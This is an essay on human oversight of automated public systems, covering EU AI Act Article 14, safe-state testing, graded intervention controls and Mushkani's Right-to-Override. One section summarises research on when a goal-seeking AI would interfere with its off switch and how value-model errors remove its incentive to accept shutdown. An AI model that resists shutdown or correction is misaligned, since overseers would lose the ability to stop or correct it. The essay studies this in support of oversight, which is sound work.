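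The Act requires that overseers be able to do four things besides stop the system: understand its limits and watch for anomalies, stay aware that they may trust it too much, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output or decide not to use the system. By the Act's own standard, an off switch is not enough. Providers need to supply these abilities only as far as is appropriate and proportionate. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law may waive this for police and border authorities. The Act gives none of these powers to passers-by, so Article 14 would not have given the residents of Battleview Drive a stop button.

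It also covers fewer public-space systems than its wording might suggest:

| System | Likely position | Date for new systems |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras that identify faces at a distance | High-risk, where the law allows them at all | 2 December 2027 |
| Cameras that only count people | Usually not high-risk | None |
| Adaptive traffic signals | High-risk if the AI is a safety component | 2 December 2027 |
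| Lifts with AI in a safety component | High-risk if lift law requires an outside body to assess them | 2 August 2028 |
| Delivery robots and other machinery | Article 14 does not apply directly, but machinery law will contain matching rules | By 2 August 2028 |
| Driverless taxis | Article 14 does not apply directly, and vehicle law is to take up similar requirements | No date in the AI Act |

These dates come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. National Law Review warns organisations not to mistake the changes for a broad pause. Even so, a city that buys a system this winter cannot yet rely on Article 14 and would have to write the same requirements into its contract.

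A provider that sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, but a private operator could keep an unchanged system for longer.

It is particularly unclear whether traffic signal software is a safety component under the amended Act. The Act defines a safety component as one intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. Software that only optimises performance or makes a service more efficient does not count as having a safety purpose. A vendor could argue that its program merely shortens queues, and a city could reply that a failure at a busy junction would endanger people. The answer may depend on whether the signal has a separate monitor.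 Many signals have one in the roadside cabinet that switches the lights to flashing if it detects green in conflicting directions, so a failure of the timing program is more likely to cause delays than collisions.

ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification published in 2024, covers the controllability of automated AI systems. It has no legal force, but it treats taking control as a transfer that takes time, uses resources and can go wrong halfway, which the image of a button leaves out. It also calls for designers to make the system's state observable, so that whoever takes over knows what the system is doing. At Cruise, for example, the remote staff connected to a car that was already partway through a manoeuvre.

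### Choosing a safe state and testing it

Choosing a safe state can begin with a list of the conditions in which the system operates. The list should include places such as bridges and tunnels, the people who may be nearby, failures of the sensors, network or power supply, and the number of units that might stop together. Developers should not write it alone. Koopman notes that Cruise staff dismissed parts of the crash scenario as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical" after it had happened. Firefighters, bus drivers and people who use wheelchairs would probably propose conditions that an engineer wouldn't.

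For each condition, the designers then ask what a halt would do, choose a safe state, and test whether the system reaches it. A few entries might look like this:

| Condition | What a halt does | Safe state | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi on a quiet street | Delays a few drivers | Parked clear of traffic | Send the stop command at several speeds and measure the distance |
| Taxi on a level crossing | Leaves it in the path of a train | Stopped beyond the tracks | Use a mock crossing, and cut the radio link at the same moment |
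| Taxi after any collision | Prevents further injury from movement, but may block a lane | Stationary until a person has checked around and under it | Place dummies in front, beside and underneath, with a deliberate error in the map |
| Lift between floors | Traps the passengers | At a floor with the doors open | Cut the power with weights on board |
| Camera analysis after a false alert | Prevents new alerts but leaves the old one with a patrol | Analysis off and the alert withdrawn | Check that the patrol receives the withdrawal |

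Every safe state has a time limit. Some of the taxis stuck in the Presidio ran out of power, and a stopped lift becomes dangerous if the people inside are ill or overheating. Designers should therefore record how long each state remains safe and who will arrive within that time.

Conditions can also overlap, as when a driverless taxi hits someone on a level crossing. Moving could injure the person further, and staying could leave them in the path of a train. No standard setting can resolve that well, but designers can decide in advance whom the car calls and what it does until that person answers.

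The system may also mistake one condition for another, as the Cruise car did, so designers need to compare the harm each error could cause. If a car treats a side impact as a frontal one, it blocks a lane. If it treats a frontal impact as a side one, it may drag a person. Suppose a city judges the dragging to be 10,000 times worse than the blocked lane. Moving the car then makes sense only if the chance that someone is underneath is below one in 10,000. Few systems could rule that out so confidently after a collision that their sensors partly missed, so staying put is the better default.

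A few successful tests are weak evidence that a stop is reliable. Twenty stops without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 14%. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and more if the conditions vary. Designers can run most of these trials in simulation, but a simulation contains only the situations someone thought to include. They still need to test the worst conditions physically, and to repeat the tests after each software update.

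### Why a system might leave its switch alone

These tests assume that the software will not interfere with the stop. A system that pursues a goal could have a reason to interfere, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) analyses when such a system would do better to leave the switch alone. In the paper's model, the system's goal is to satisfy a particular person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or let the person decide whether to switch it off.

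Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A person who can tell which case applies will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring to that person is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The system gains by deferring because the person's decision reflects information the system lacks.

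People make mistakes, however. If the person misjudges good and bad actions at the same rate *e*, the good action goes ahead 1 − *e* of the time and the bad one *e* of the time. Deferring is then worth 6(1 − *e*) − 8*e*, or 6 − 14*e*, which is better than switching off only if *e* is below about 0.43.

The margin for human error shrinks as the system becomes more confident. If the action is good with probability 0.9, acting immediately is worth 7 and deferring to a human with error rate *e* is worth 9 − 11*e*, so deferring is better only when *e* is below about 0.18. A system that is certain the action is good gains nothing by deferring, even to a perfect judge. Designers therefore have a reason to make sure a system represents its uncertainty accurately. In the Cruise crash, the software treated a doubtful side impact as certain, which left no reason to wait for the remote staff.

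The model assumes that the system shares the person's interests and has reasonable beliefs about its own uncertainty, and that the person answers in time. Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that programming errors in the system's account of what people value can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. He suggested relying on something simpler, such as one small module that engineers can verify separately. This resembles the old argument for wiring an emergency stop outside the software.

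The model also sets the value of being switched off at zero, which is wrong for a taxi on a level crossing, where stopping is dangerous. It has only one person in charge, but in a street the passenger, the cyclist behind and the driver of the next bus may all judge the same action differently. The model's only options are to allow the action or switch the system off, but the bus driver wants the taxi to carry on and pull in a little further along.

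## Designing controls between a full stop and no intervention

The bus driver wants to change the taxi's behaviour slightly, and only for the next few seconds. A stop would leave the taxi in the way, and a new routing policy would come too late. Schmidt and Herrmann proposed "intervention user interfaces" in 2017 for changes of about this size. The systems they had in mind normally run without input, so the interface stays in the background until someone needs it. The interface then shows what the system is doing, suggests ways to change it and applies the chosen change immediately. Afterwards the automation continues as before.

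The term "granularity of control" refers to the number of actions a person needs to get a result. Someone parking an ordinary car checks and corrects its movement every 100 to 500 milliseconds. A driver with a parking assistant takes only two steps, choosing a space and starting the manoeuvre, and the owner of a fully automated car gets out and leaves it to park. An intervention lets a person return to finer control for a while without having to keep it up. It also lets designers put a system into use without anticipating every exception, as long as someone is on hand to deal with the ones they missed. An empty taxi often has nobody on hand to do this.

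People can intervene in what a system senses, decides or does. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) gives the example of a self-parking car that is about to roll onto the unprotected soil around a tree. The driver can stand between the car and the tree so that the sensors detect an obstacle, tell the car to keep a greater distance this time, or press a button whenever it should change direction. Any of these would protect the tree, but standing in front of a moving car is a poor way to give it an instruction. The residents of Battleview Drive couldn't change the cars' routing, so they used a child-shaped sign to influence what the sensors detected.

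### Six design principles

Schmidt and Herrmann derived six principles from computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's "golden rules" of interface design. Those rules assume that a person gives frequent commands and sees a response to each one, which is not true of a system that mostly runs by itself. The examples below are invented.

| Principle | What it requires | Example in a public place |
|---|---|---|
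| Expectability and predictability | Automated behaviour does not surprise people, and they can understand how it develops | A display at a crossing counts down to the walk signal |
| Communicate options for intervention | People can see what they can change, without constant prompts | A panel in a library offers "30 more minutes" shortly before the lights go off |
| Exploration of interventions | People can safely try a change or preview its effects | A traffic engineer sees the predicted queues before changing a signal |
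| Easy reversal | People can undo the effects of the automation and of their own intervention | A guard withdraws a false alert, or restores one withdrawn by mistake |
| Minimise required attention | People do not have to watch the system or remember its earlier settings | The heating in a town hall returns to its programme without a note of the old temperature |
| Communicate how control is shared | People can tell what the machine controls and what a person controls | A light on a delivery robot shows that remote staff are steering |

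Some of these principles conflict. A system that demands little attention gives little feedback, but people need feedback to notice that they should intervene. Schmidt and Herrmann call this the feedback dilemma and do not claim to have solved it.

Familiar controls can also become ambiguous once a machine is automated. If the passenger in a self-driving car presses the accelerator and then lets go, they may want the car to slow down or to take over the speed again. Even a corridor light with a motion sensor has this problem. Someone who turns it off by hand may want it off until the next person walks past, until tomorrow evening or until further notice, and an ordinary switch gives them no way to indicate which.

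Schmidt and Herrmann accept that people often cannot undo an action itself and may only be able to reverse its effects. A guard can withdraw an alert from a patrol's screen but cannot take back questions the patrol has already asked someone in the street.

### The truck brake

An emergency braking system in a truck detects an imminent collision, warns the driver and brakes if necessary. Drivers may have an understandable reason for switching it off, even if they then forget about it. Herrmann describes a car that joins the motorway close in front of the truck, causing the system to brake when the driver considers it unnecessary.

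With only an on-off switch, this driver must either accept the truck braking when he doesn't want it to or go without the system's protection for the rest of the trip.

Herrmann proposes a button that pauses the braking for a set time. The system stays active in the background during the pause, so it can take over again at once. When the time is up, it switches itself back on and signals that it has done so. An emergency stop, by contrast, shuts the process down completely, and the restart may be slow and expensive, so people put off using it and let a faulty process run or work around it.

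Failing to brake can be fatal. IGARR's *Draft change to the UN Regulation No. 131* (2022) cites studies from six European countries in which rear-end crashes involving heavy vehicles killed more than 1,000 people between 2016 and 2018. In more than half of the crashes, the heavy vehicle hit a vehicle that was stationary or had just stopped.

Regulators have since adopted something close to Herrmann's button. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2022) reports that crash investigators in Germany found new lorries whose drivers had switched off the braking system. Revised UN rules let a driver switch it off for only 15 minutes, after which it comes back on automatically. According to the German Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport, these rules apply to new vehicle types from September 2025 and to all new vehicles from September 2028. Lorries with a plain on-off switch will therefore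 be on the road for many years.

A truck at 80 km/h covers 20 km in those 15 minutes. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, Germany had earlier suggested a tighter limit. Drivers could have switched the braking off only below 30 km/h, and it would have come back on above that speed. This would have kept the system on in normal motorway traffic, but it would not have helped the driver in Herrmann's example.

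Sources differ on why drivers switch the system off. Herrmann, Schmidt and Degeling, in *From Interaction to Intervention*, blame frequent false warnings. ETSC reports that drivers apparently do it regularly to follow the vehicle in front more closely. The German ministry cites road tests by the Federal Highway Research Institute that found no false warnings or false braking on motorways, apart from a few cases at construction sites. Those tests make it harder to explain the habit by false alarms alone, though they don't rule out false alarms in older trucks or braking that was technically justified but annoyed the driver.

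A timer solves only the problem of forgetting, because a driver who wants to tailgate can press the button again every 15 minutes. Herrmann and his co-authors suggest that the design could make it harder to repeat an intervention frequently, or that two people should have to agree to start one while either could end it. The two-person rule wouldn't help someone alone in a cab, but it could work in a control room.

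The driver in Herrmann's example may not need a 15-minute pause. *Reglamento n.o 131 de las Naciones Unidas* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), the Spanish text of the UN rules, lets the driver overrule the braking at any moment by a deliberate action, such as pressing the accelerator to the floor. The override lasts for a single manoeuvre, so the driver has nothing to switch back on. The rules also require a signal whenever the system is off, and false reactions must not be so common that they tempt drivers to deactivate it.

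### Six levels at one crossing

Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by the mental effort they take, especially the planning. At the lowest level, a person only decides when the automation should resume, while at the highest they must work out how changing one system will affect several others.

Each level has one version for continuous control, such as driving, heating or adaptive traffic signals, and another for decisions about individual cases, such as alerts from a street camera. The simplest intervention there is to reject a single alert.

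A hypothetical crossing outside a clinic shows how the levels might work in a public place. The road is 12 metres wide. The software sets how long people wait for the walk signal, up to 60 seconds, and how long they then have to cross, up to 14 seconds. It ends the crossing time early if the road is clear. Someone walking at 1.2 metres per second needs 10 seconds to cross, but a patient with a walking frame who moves at half that speed needs 20, which is 6 seconds more than the software's maximum.

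| Level | Who acts, and why | What changes | When it ends | Who else is affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pause | A control-room operator sees that a parked van is blocking the pedestrian detector | A fixed-time fallback replaces the adaptive program | When the van leaves, or after 30 minutes unless the operator renews it | Drivers stop at red even when nobody is crossing |
| 2. Take over in detail | A police officer at the roadside helps to evacuate the clinic after a fire alarm | The officer changes the lights by hand and holds traffic until everyone is across | When the officer hands back control and the road is clear | Drivers, and an ambulance trying to reach the clinic |
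| 3. Change a threshold for now | A traffic engineer gets a call about an afternoon session for patients with new hips | The longest crossing time rises from 14 to 22 seconds | At 5 pm the same day | Drivers and bus passengers wait up to eight seconds more each time |
| 4. Experiment | The engineer wants to know whether shorter waits mean fewer people crossing on red | The longest wait falls from 60 to 40 seconds on alternate mornings | After two weeks, or at once if traffic backs up to the next junction | Everyone on the road takes part in a trial, mostly without knowing it |
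| 5. Set a rule for a future period | In September, the engineer prepares for the clinic's vaccination days | The 22-second limit will apply on four Saturday mornings in October | At 1 pm each Saturday, and for good after the fourth | Weekend traffic, and patients if the clinic moves a date and forgets to tell the engineer |
| 6. Manage effects across systems | The engineer works with the bus company when roadworks send extra buses past the clinic | The crossing keeps its 22 seconds, while the neighbouring signals and the buses' priority system adjust | When the diversion ends and all the systems return to normal together | People in side streets and at the next crossing wait longer |

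None of these interventions should be able to disable basic protections, such as the one that prevents green lights in conflicting directions. At level 1, the adaptive program pauses but the lights stay on.

At level 2, the system should warn the officer and wait for a reply before returning the signal to automatic control. A truck's braking system can safely come back on after 15 minutes, but a signal that switched back on a timer might give traffic a green light while the officer was standing in the road. If the officer doesn't reply, the system can hold traffic at red until the detectors show that the road is clear.

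Changing a threshold at level 3 has an advantage over switching to a fixed timing because the software keeps adapting within the new limit. Suppose 30 groups use the crossing each hour. A fixed crossing time of 22 seconds rather than 14 would add as much as four minutes of red light for drivers every hour. If only six of the groups need the extra eight seconds, raising the limit instead would add 48 seconds.

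The same change can count as level 3 or level 4, depending on whether anyone is trying to learn from it. In Herrmann's example of an experiment, a plant operator doubts a warning that a pump is about to fail. She raises the alarm threshold, then checks old cases to see whether the new setting would still have caught the real failures. The traffic engineer could similarly run last month's detector records through the software with the shorter wait before trying it on patients.

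At levels 5 and 6, the engineer may not discover a mistake for weeks, or may see its effects only at another junction, so a written end date and a preview are more important for these interventions than a fast button.

### Why expiry matters in a shared place

Herrmann uses an office coffee machine to explain expiry. A knob lets someone add more water or coffee than usual to one cup, and the machine then returns to its preset amounts. If the knob changed the preset, the next person would get weak coffee without knowing why. Herrmann argues that people who share a system must be able to rely on finding it as they expect, especially where giving each of them a personal version would be too expensive.

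When someone changes a setting in an office, the next person can at least ask around. A pedestrian at a crossing has probably never met whoever changed the setting and can't inspect it. She may have learned from experience that she has just enough time to get across. The owner of a private device who forgets to undo a change usually suffers for it, but a traffic engineer who does the same may not, because they may never use that crossing.

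An intervention can end when a condition is met instead of after a set time. In *Intervention and EUD*, Herrmann, Lentzsch and Degeling discuss a fall detector under the carpet of an older person's home, which someone turns off because visiting grandchildren are rolling on the floor. A two-hour timer might run out while the children are still playing and cause a false alarm, or it might leave the grandparent unprotected for an hour after they have gone home. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that monitoring should resume when the grandparent is alone again. This is better than a timer, provided the system can reliably detect that the person is alone.

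Interventions need a limit on where they apply as well as when. Herrmann and colleagues also describe a teenager who keeps the window blinds down until two in the afternoon, with a command that affects the whole house instead of one bedroom. They conclude that other people should be able to see such a change and negotiate over it. In a station or a library, the people affected may be strangers who are present for only a few minutes, so a notice with an end time, such as "lights dimmed in this room until 3 pm", would be more practical than a negotiation.

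The same authors propose temporary controls for visitors, such as a way to turn off a voice assistant during a private conversation. The setting would revert when the visitor left. This is closer to a passer-by's situation, since a visitor doesn't own the system and never agreed to its terms. But a visitor to a home has a host nearby who can object, and many public places lack that kind of supervision.

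### From repeated intervention to reconfiguration

Herrmann recommends recording each intervention, ideally with the reason, so that the operator can notice patterns. If almost everyone in the office adds water to their coffee, for example, somebody should change the preset. In the clinic example, an engineer who has raised the crossing limit on 12 of the last 20 working days is already treating 22 seconds as normal. Making 22 seconds the default would save work and protect patients on days when the clinic forgets to call.

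Herrmann, Lentzsch and Degeling point out that after a lasting change, people may use a temporary intervention to go back to the earlier behaviour. For example, the engineer could restore the 14-second limit for a week while the clinic is closed.

Software could propose some of these changes. Herrmann suggests that if truck drivers pause the automatic braking at every motorway entrance, the system could use location data to suppress it there and give a clear warning in the cab instead. The reason for the interventions matters as much as their number, because if ETSC is right that drivers want to follow more closely, the software would remove the protection exactly where they tailgate. Herrmann wants people to make the final decision on a reconfiguration, and Herrmann and colleagues would have the affected users negotiate it or someone in authority approve it.

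A log of interventions also covers only the people who have a control. Everyone in the office can turn the knob on the coffee machine, but patients who can't get across the road in 14 seconds have no way to adjust the crossing time. If nobody at the clinic calls the engineer, the log stays empty, and the operator shouldn't take that as a sign that patients are satisfied. The operator should also count how often someone is still in the road when the crossing time runs out, and ask at the clinic whether some patients have started to avoid the crossing.

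Records of interventions create a privacy problem. In *Intervention and EUD*, Herrmann and colleagues note that a person's decision to withhold or delete data can reveal more than the ordinary data. An operator probably needs to know that someone turned off a camera's analysis at a particular entrance, but it doesn't always need to keep the name of the person who asked.

### Firefighters' control of lifts

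Lifts have had graded controls for decades. Shneiderman (2022), in *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, mentions that firefighters and furniture movers can take control of them temporarily. The firefighters' version is particularly well developed. Codes differ between countries, but the arrangement common in North America has three steps:

1. **Recall.** A smoke detector or a key switch in the lobby sends the lifts to a set floor, where they open their doors and stop answering calls. If the smoke is on that floor, they go to another one. This lets passengers out and keeps them from riding to the fire.
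2. **Control from inside the car.** A firefighter turns a key in the lift, which then obeys only the buttons inside it. On arrival the doors stay shut until the firefighter holds down the "open" button. If she lets go before they are fully open, they close again, so she can shut out heat or smoke simply by taking her finger off the button. Another position of the key keeps the lift waiting with its doors open.
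3. **Return to service.** Turning off the key inside the lift sends it back to the recall floor. The lift does not start carrying passengers again until someone also resets the switch in the lobby.

The recall works like a stop with a safe state, and the key inside the car gives the kind of detailed control Herrmann puts at level 2. But the controls don't expire on a timer. If they did, the lift might strand a crew upstairs or answer a call from the burning floor.

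Forgetting to restore the automation also does less harm with lifts than with a truck. If firefighters leave without resetting the lifts, people in the lobby notice within minutes and call someone. A truck runs normally with its emergency braking off, so the driver may not notice until he needs it. An automatic return therefore suits cases where people could easily forget to turn the automation back on and its absence is dangerous, while a deliberate return is better when the automation could hurt someone by coming back too early.

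Furniture movers get a milder override. Their key reserves one lift so that it doesn't respond to calls from other floors, and neighbours mostly just have to wait longer. A fire recall takes priority over the key.

Few public-space systems will be as easy to control as a lift. A lift moves up and down and opens its doors, and firefighters can learn one procedure that works in many buildings. They train with it, and inspectors test it. An adaptive traffic signal or a robotaxi has far more possible states, and its vendor may change the software every few weeks.

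### What people wanted in their homes

Nilsson, Crabtree and colleagues (2019), in *Breaching the Future*, asked potential users what they would expect from autonomous systems in the home. They adapted sociologist Harold Garfinkel's "breaching experiment", which disturbs people's sense of a familiar situation to bring out expectations they normally leave unspoken. The researchers showed participants slides about Donald, a man who lives in a smart home and doesn't understand technology very well. Participants didn't use a real system.

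The slides showed temperature control, automatic shopping, energy saving and lifestyle monitoring, each first working perfectly and then going badly wrong. When they went wrong, windows opened for no apparent reason, lights went out while Donald was using them, and the house sent his old car for recycling without asking him.

The researchers held, recorded and transcribed two group discussions of about 75 minutes each, with 32 people in total. Twenty were university staff, who came for a free pizza lunch, and 12 were visitors to the 2016 Mozilla Festival. Participants were enthusiastic at first and often dismissed Donald's troubles as temporary technical faults. They began to see problems when they imagined the systems in their own homes.

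One participant said that "the most important thing on a machine is the off button". He was thinking of a car that won't start because its owner has had a couple of beers, even though someone is bleeding to death and has to get to hospital. Another agreed in principle but asked what form the switch should take, since nobody would want it to work at 70 miles an hour on a motorway.

A third participant pointed out that turning off everything smart would take away the cruise control and the automatic gearbox. She preferred a "sliding scale" of how smart the car should be. Nilsson and colleagues conclude that people expect to be able to switch off an autonomous system, though they may need to do so only in critical situations, and otherwise expect to adjust its intelligence to the circumstances. Other participants wanted to schedule what the house did around their own routines, which resembles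 Herrmann's level 5.

The study is about homes, although this part of the conversation was about cars. A household can usually agree on its settings or decide not to buy the system. One participant noted that tenants in social housing may have less choice, because a landlord can put solar panels on the roof without asking. In this respect, they are more like people in a public place.

Nilsson and colleagues argue that the expectations they found are common knowledge, and so are shared by far more people than the 32 participants. That may be true of the off switch, but it is more doubtful for the sliding scale, because the participants were university staff and visitors to a technology festival, who probably enjoy adjusting settings more than most people do. The participants also described controls they would like, which is weak evidence that they would use them correctly.

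### Doubts about graded controls

Herrmann acknowledges that he derived the six levels from a psychological theory of how people plan and regulate their actions, and did not test them experimentally. He found individual examples, such as a "party button" that keeps the heating on for one night, but no complete, systematically designed intervention interface. He adds that laboratory studies are difficult because interventions respond to rare problems that researchers can't easily anticipate or reproduce.

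The order of the levels is also debatable. Herrmann puts detailed control at level 2 partly because people can use routines they already have, as a driver does when she takes the wheel. A police officer who has worked a signal by hand only once has no such routine. She would probably find it easier to choose "longer crossing time until 5 pm" from a short list, although that is a level 3 intervention. A designer should find out what the likely users already know before deciding which controls are simple.

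Most of the examples come from cars, homes and workplaces, where the person who intervenes is usually a driver, resident or employee. These people use the system repeatedly and can learn from their mistakes, whereas a passer-by may meet a delivery robot only once. Herrmann would let designers leave out options that don't suit the setting. At the clinic, this might mean putting a pause and manual control at the roadside and the other four levels in the control room. This would simplify the roadside panel but leave people on the pavement with only the crossing button.

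More controls also give people more ways to misunderstand who is doing what. In *From Interaction to Intervention*, Herrmann and colleagues cite the 2013 crash landing of Asiana Airlines flight 214 at San Francisco as a reason to show the status of an intervention clearly at all times. The pilots had not realised that the automatic throttle was no longer maintaining the aircraft's speed. People who use a plain off switch at least know that the automation has stopped, but after a partial intervention they have to know which part is still working, and they may need to react quickly if they get it wrong.

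Graded controls shouldn't replace an emergency stop where the machine needs one, and the stop should work the same way whatever intervention is in progress.

People may also use the additional controls badly or selfishly. A shopkeeper might ask for shorter crossing times to keep customers' cars moving, and a bored guard might raise an alert threshold to have fewer alerts to handle. Shneiderman warns against both excessive automation and excessive human control, and thinks machines should sometimes prevent unsafe acts such as following another car too closely. He also asks whether a car should refuse to go more than 20 mph over the speed limit, which would save many lives but could delay a parent driving an injured child to hospital.

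Designers can make misuse harder by limiting how often a control works. In one example from *Intervention and EUD*, a person whose fall detector has gone off by mistake can cancel the alarm with a five-digit code within one minute, but only once an hour. This limit stops someone from cancelling one alarm after another without thinking, but it also means that a second false alarm within the hour will bring somebody to the door.

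## Giving city authorities and residents the power to intervene

A patient who can't cross the road outside the clinic in 14 seconds needs someone there to ring the traffic engineer, and the engineer has to agree to help. Under Mushkani's proposed Right-to-Override, any resident, including that patient, could formally ask for an automated system to be paused, and named public bodies could order a pause. The right would cover electricity supply, public buildings and traffic signals, whether a city runs them itself or contracts them out, but not driverless taxis. For those, a city would need another measure, such as a geofencing directive, which is an official order for automated vehicles to leave or avoid a marked area.

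Engineering standards describe how to stop a machine safely, and AI laws require that somebody can stop it. Mushkani argues that neither fully settles who outside the operator may stop it, on what evidence, or what state the machine should then enter.

### Three levels of authority

| Level | Who can act | Grounds | Longest pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator stop | Duty engineers | An immediate risk to safety or to the integrity of the system | 4 hours |
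| 2. Municipal pause | A designated municipal controller | A measure of equity, accessibility or service quality has passed its limit | 72 hours |
| 3. Civic board hold | A standing board with community representatives | Harm that is material, persistent or systemic | 30 days |

The people who need the least evidence to pause the system can pause it for the shortest time. Engineers can act before they have all the facts if immediate harm is plausible, but they must log the pause, and a review follows. The controller and the board must cite a measurement that has passed an agreed limit, and a board hold also requires a plan for reducing the harm. People at every level can only switch the system to its fallback, not improvise a new policy. Each override leads to a public notice, a machine-readable log and a report, and the board publishes statistics every year.

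A resident's request doesn't pause a system, because the controller or the board still has to decide. Mushkani sets no deadline for that decision and no appeal against a refusal, so a resident could file a request and hear nothing, as neighbours on Battleview Drive said happened with Waymo. The rules also leave open whether the board can renew a hold after 30 days if the operator hasn't fixed the problem. A city that adopted the rules would have to settle all three points.

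### Measuring who bears the harm

The limits apply to four measurements, which Mushkani calls monitors. Any one of them is enough to trigger a response.

| Monitor | What it measures | Default trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity ratio, *D* | How heavily harm falls on a designated group compared with everyone else | 1.2 or more |
| Hazard rate, *R* | The predicted number of dangerous events per hour | 0.0001 or more, or about one event in 14 months of continuous running |
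| Accessibility downtime, *A* | Minutes in a 24-hour period when a group lacks accessible service | 30 or more |
| Service quality, *Q* | Performance against the agreed level of service | At or below a limit set for each service |

The disparity ratio compares rates of harm instead of totals. In a power shortage, the harm is the electricity that people wanted and did not get, and the baseline is the electricity they wanted. If *h*₁ and *b*₁ are the average harm and baseline for the designated group, and *h*₂ and *b*₂ are those for everyone else, then

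*D* = (*h*₁ ÷ *b*₁) ÷ (*h*₂ ÷ *b*₂).

A value of 1 means that both groups go without the same share of the electricity they need. If older tenants go without 6% and everyone else goes without 4%, *D* is 1.5, which is above the default limit.

Mushkani offers the defaults as illustrations and expects each city to choose its own, using an audit method from the same paper. A steering group of municipal staff and leaders of community organisations advised on the monitors, thresholds and fallbacks but did not endorse any particular number.

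The ratio can't be calculated when the other group loses nothing, because that would mean dividing by zero. Over 15 minutes, a single blown transformer could push it well past 1.2. A city therefore has to decide how long a period to average it over. A long period smooths out accidents but delays the response to a real problem.

Monitors can also miss the harm that people complain about. In the traffic simulation, they cover vehicle delay, pedestrian waiting time near sensitive sites, and bus regularity. None of these would measure the difficulty the clinic's patients have, because it begins after the light has changed. Since the controller and the board must cite a monitor, they might have to turn down a good request until somebody added a monitor that covered it.

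### From measurement to fallback

Mushkani's algorithm places a gate between the automated policy and the equipment it controls:

1. The policy proposes its next action, and the software updates the monitors.
2. If every monitor is within its limit, the action goes ahead.
3. If any monitor is outside its limit, the software looks up the appropriate level of response.
4. It logs the evidence, notifies the people concerned and applies the fallback for that level.
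5. It starts a timer, and a review begins.

Nobody has to approve the fourth step, even though the policy rules require a controller or a board to make the decision at levels 2 and 3. At those levels, the algorithm works more like McDermid's automated off switch than like an override. A city could let the software apply the fallback for a few hours and require the controller to confirm it after that.

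The algorithm also has no rule for returning to the original policy. If the disparity ratio drops because the fallback is working, switching back is likely to push it up again. Unless somebody corrects the original policy first, the system will alternate between the two.

The fallbacks are deliberately simple:

- **Power.** Cuts rotate between areas, with a cap on the disparity between groups, and circuits that serve clinics and lifts keep their supply. Machine learning plays no part in dispatching electricity. A fixed procedure does this instead and keeps the network able to survive the loss of any one component.
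- **Buildings.** Occupied rooms stay between 20 and 24°C, with carbon dioxide below 1,000 parts per million. The heating does not drop for the night while a protected group, such as older people, is in the building.
- **Traffic signals.** The lights follow a fixed timetable with a walk phase in every cycle and never show pedestrians red for more than 60 seconds. Buses get priority on chosen routes.

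Grid engineers will recognise much of the first one, because North American reliability rules already provide for automatic power cuts in a set pattern when the network's frequency falls too low. Mushkani adds unfairness as a reason for switching and lets people outside the utility ask for it.

### A gap in the guarantee

Mushkani offers a short proof that the fallback keeps disparity within bounds. The lemma is that if the designated group's rate of loss is at most τ times everyone else's at every step, where τ is a cap such as 1.2, then the ratio for the whole period is also at most τ. Mushkani proves this by adding up the steps and dividing by the total baselines.

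That conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a shortage lasts two hours, and both groups lose half of their supply in the first hour and a tenth in the second, so the ratio is 1 in each hour. The protected group needs 20 MWh in the first hour and 10 in the second, while everyone else needs 40 and then 80. The protected group loses 11 of its 30 MWh, or 37%, and everyone else loses 28 of 120, or 23%. The ratio over the two hours is 1.57, well above the cap, because the protected group needed most of its electricity when the cuts were worst.

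The lemma holds if the two groups' demand stays in the same proportion, or if the others' rate of loss is constant. Neither condition is safe to assume in a real shortage, because people who depend on electric heating or medical equipment may use power at different hours from their neighbours. An engineer can restore the guarantee by applying the cap to the running totals, so that a group that has already lost too much gets more protection in the next step.

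### Three simulations

Mushkani tested the scheme on synthetic data in three settings.

| Setting | Result | Original policy | With the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power shortage | Disparity ratio | 5.61 | 0.69 |
| | Energy the protected group went without | 49.72 MWh | 14.22 MWh |
| | Energy everyone else went without | 26.78 MWh | 62.29 MWh |
| | Total shortfall | 76.51 MWh | 76.51 MWh |
| Community centre | Hours of discomfort for older visitors | 2 | 0 |
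| | Energy used by the building | 6,920.5 kWh | 6,997.5 kWh |
| Traffic signals | Median pedestrian wait | 90.4 s | 55.9 s |
| | Mean pedestrian wait | 102.8 s | 54.6 s |
| | Mean vehicle delay | 48.2 s | 54.2 s |
| | Mean deviation from bus schedule spacing | 1.59 min | 0.87 min |

The first simulation covers one day in 15-minute steps. The protected group consists of customers with medical or accessibility needs. Mushkani does not report how much electricity each group wanted. Under the original policy, the protected group lost 1.86 times as much energy as everyone else and the disparity ratio was 5.61, so the others' demand must have been about three times as large. The figures for the second run give the same result.

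With demand divided one to three, the protected group would have lost about 19 MWh under equal treatment and about 21.8 MWh under a fallback that only just met the cap of 1.2. It actually lost 14.22 MWh, well below its equal share, probably because the fallback reserved the supply of some circuits. The ratio of 0.69 means that the heavier relative burden shifted to everyone else, who lost 1.45 times as large a share of their electricity as the protected group did. If the city had applied the same monitor to the general customers, the fallback itself would have set it off.

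This may still be the right result. A cut that stops a ventilator in one flat may only interrupt a television programme next door, but the ratio counts both as the same lost energy. Still, the override moved about 35.5 MWh of shortfall from one group to another, and a city should decide openly how much shortfall it is willing to shift this way. Mushkani's cap applies only to the designated group, so there is no limit on how badly the others can do.

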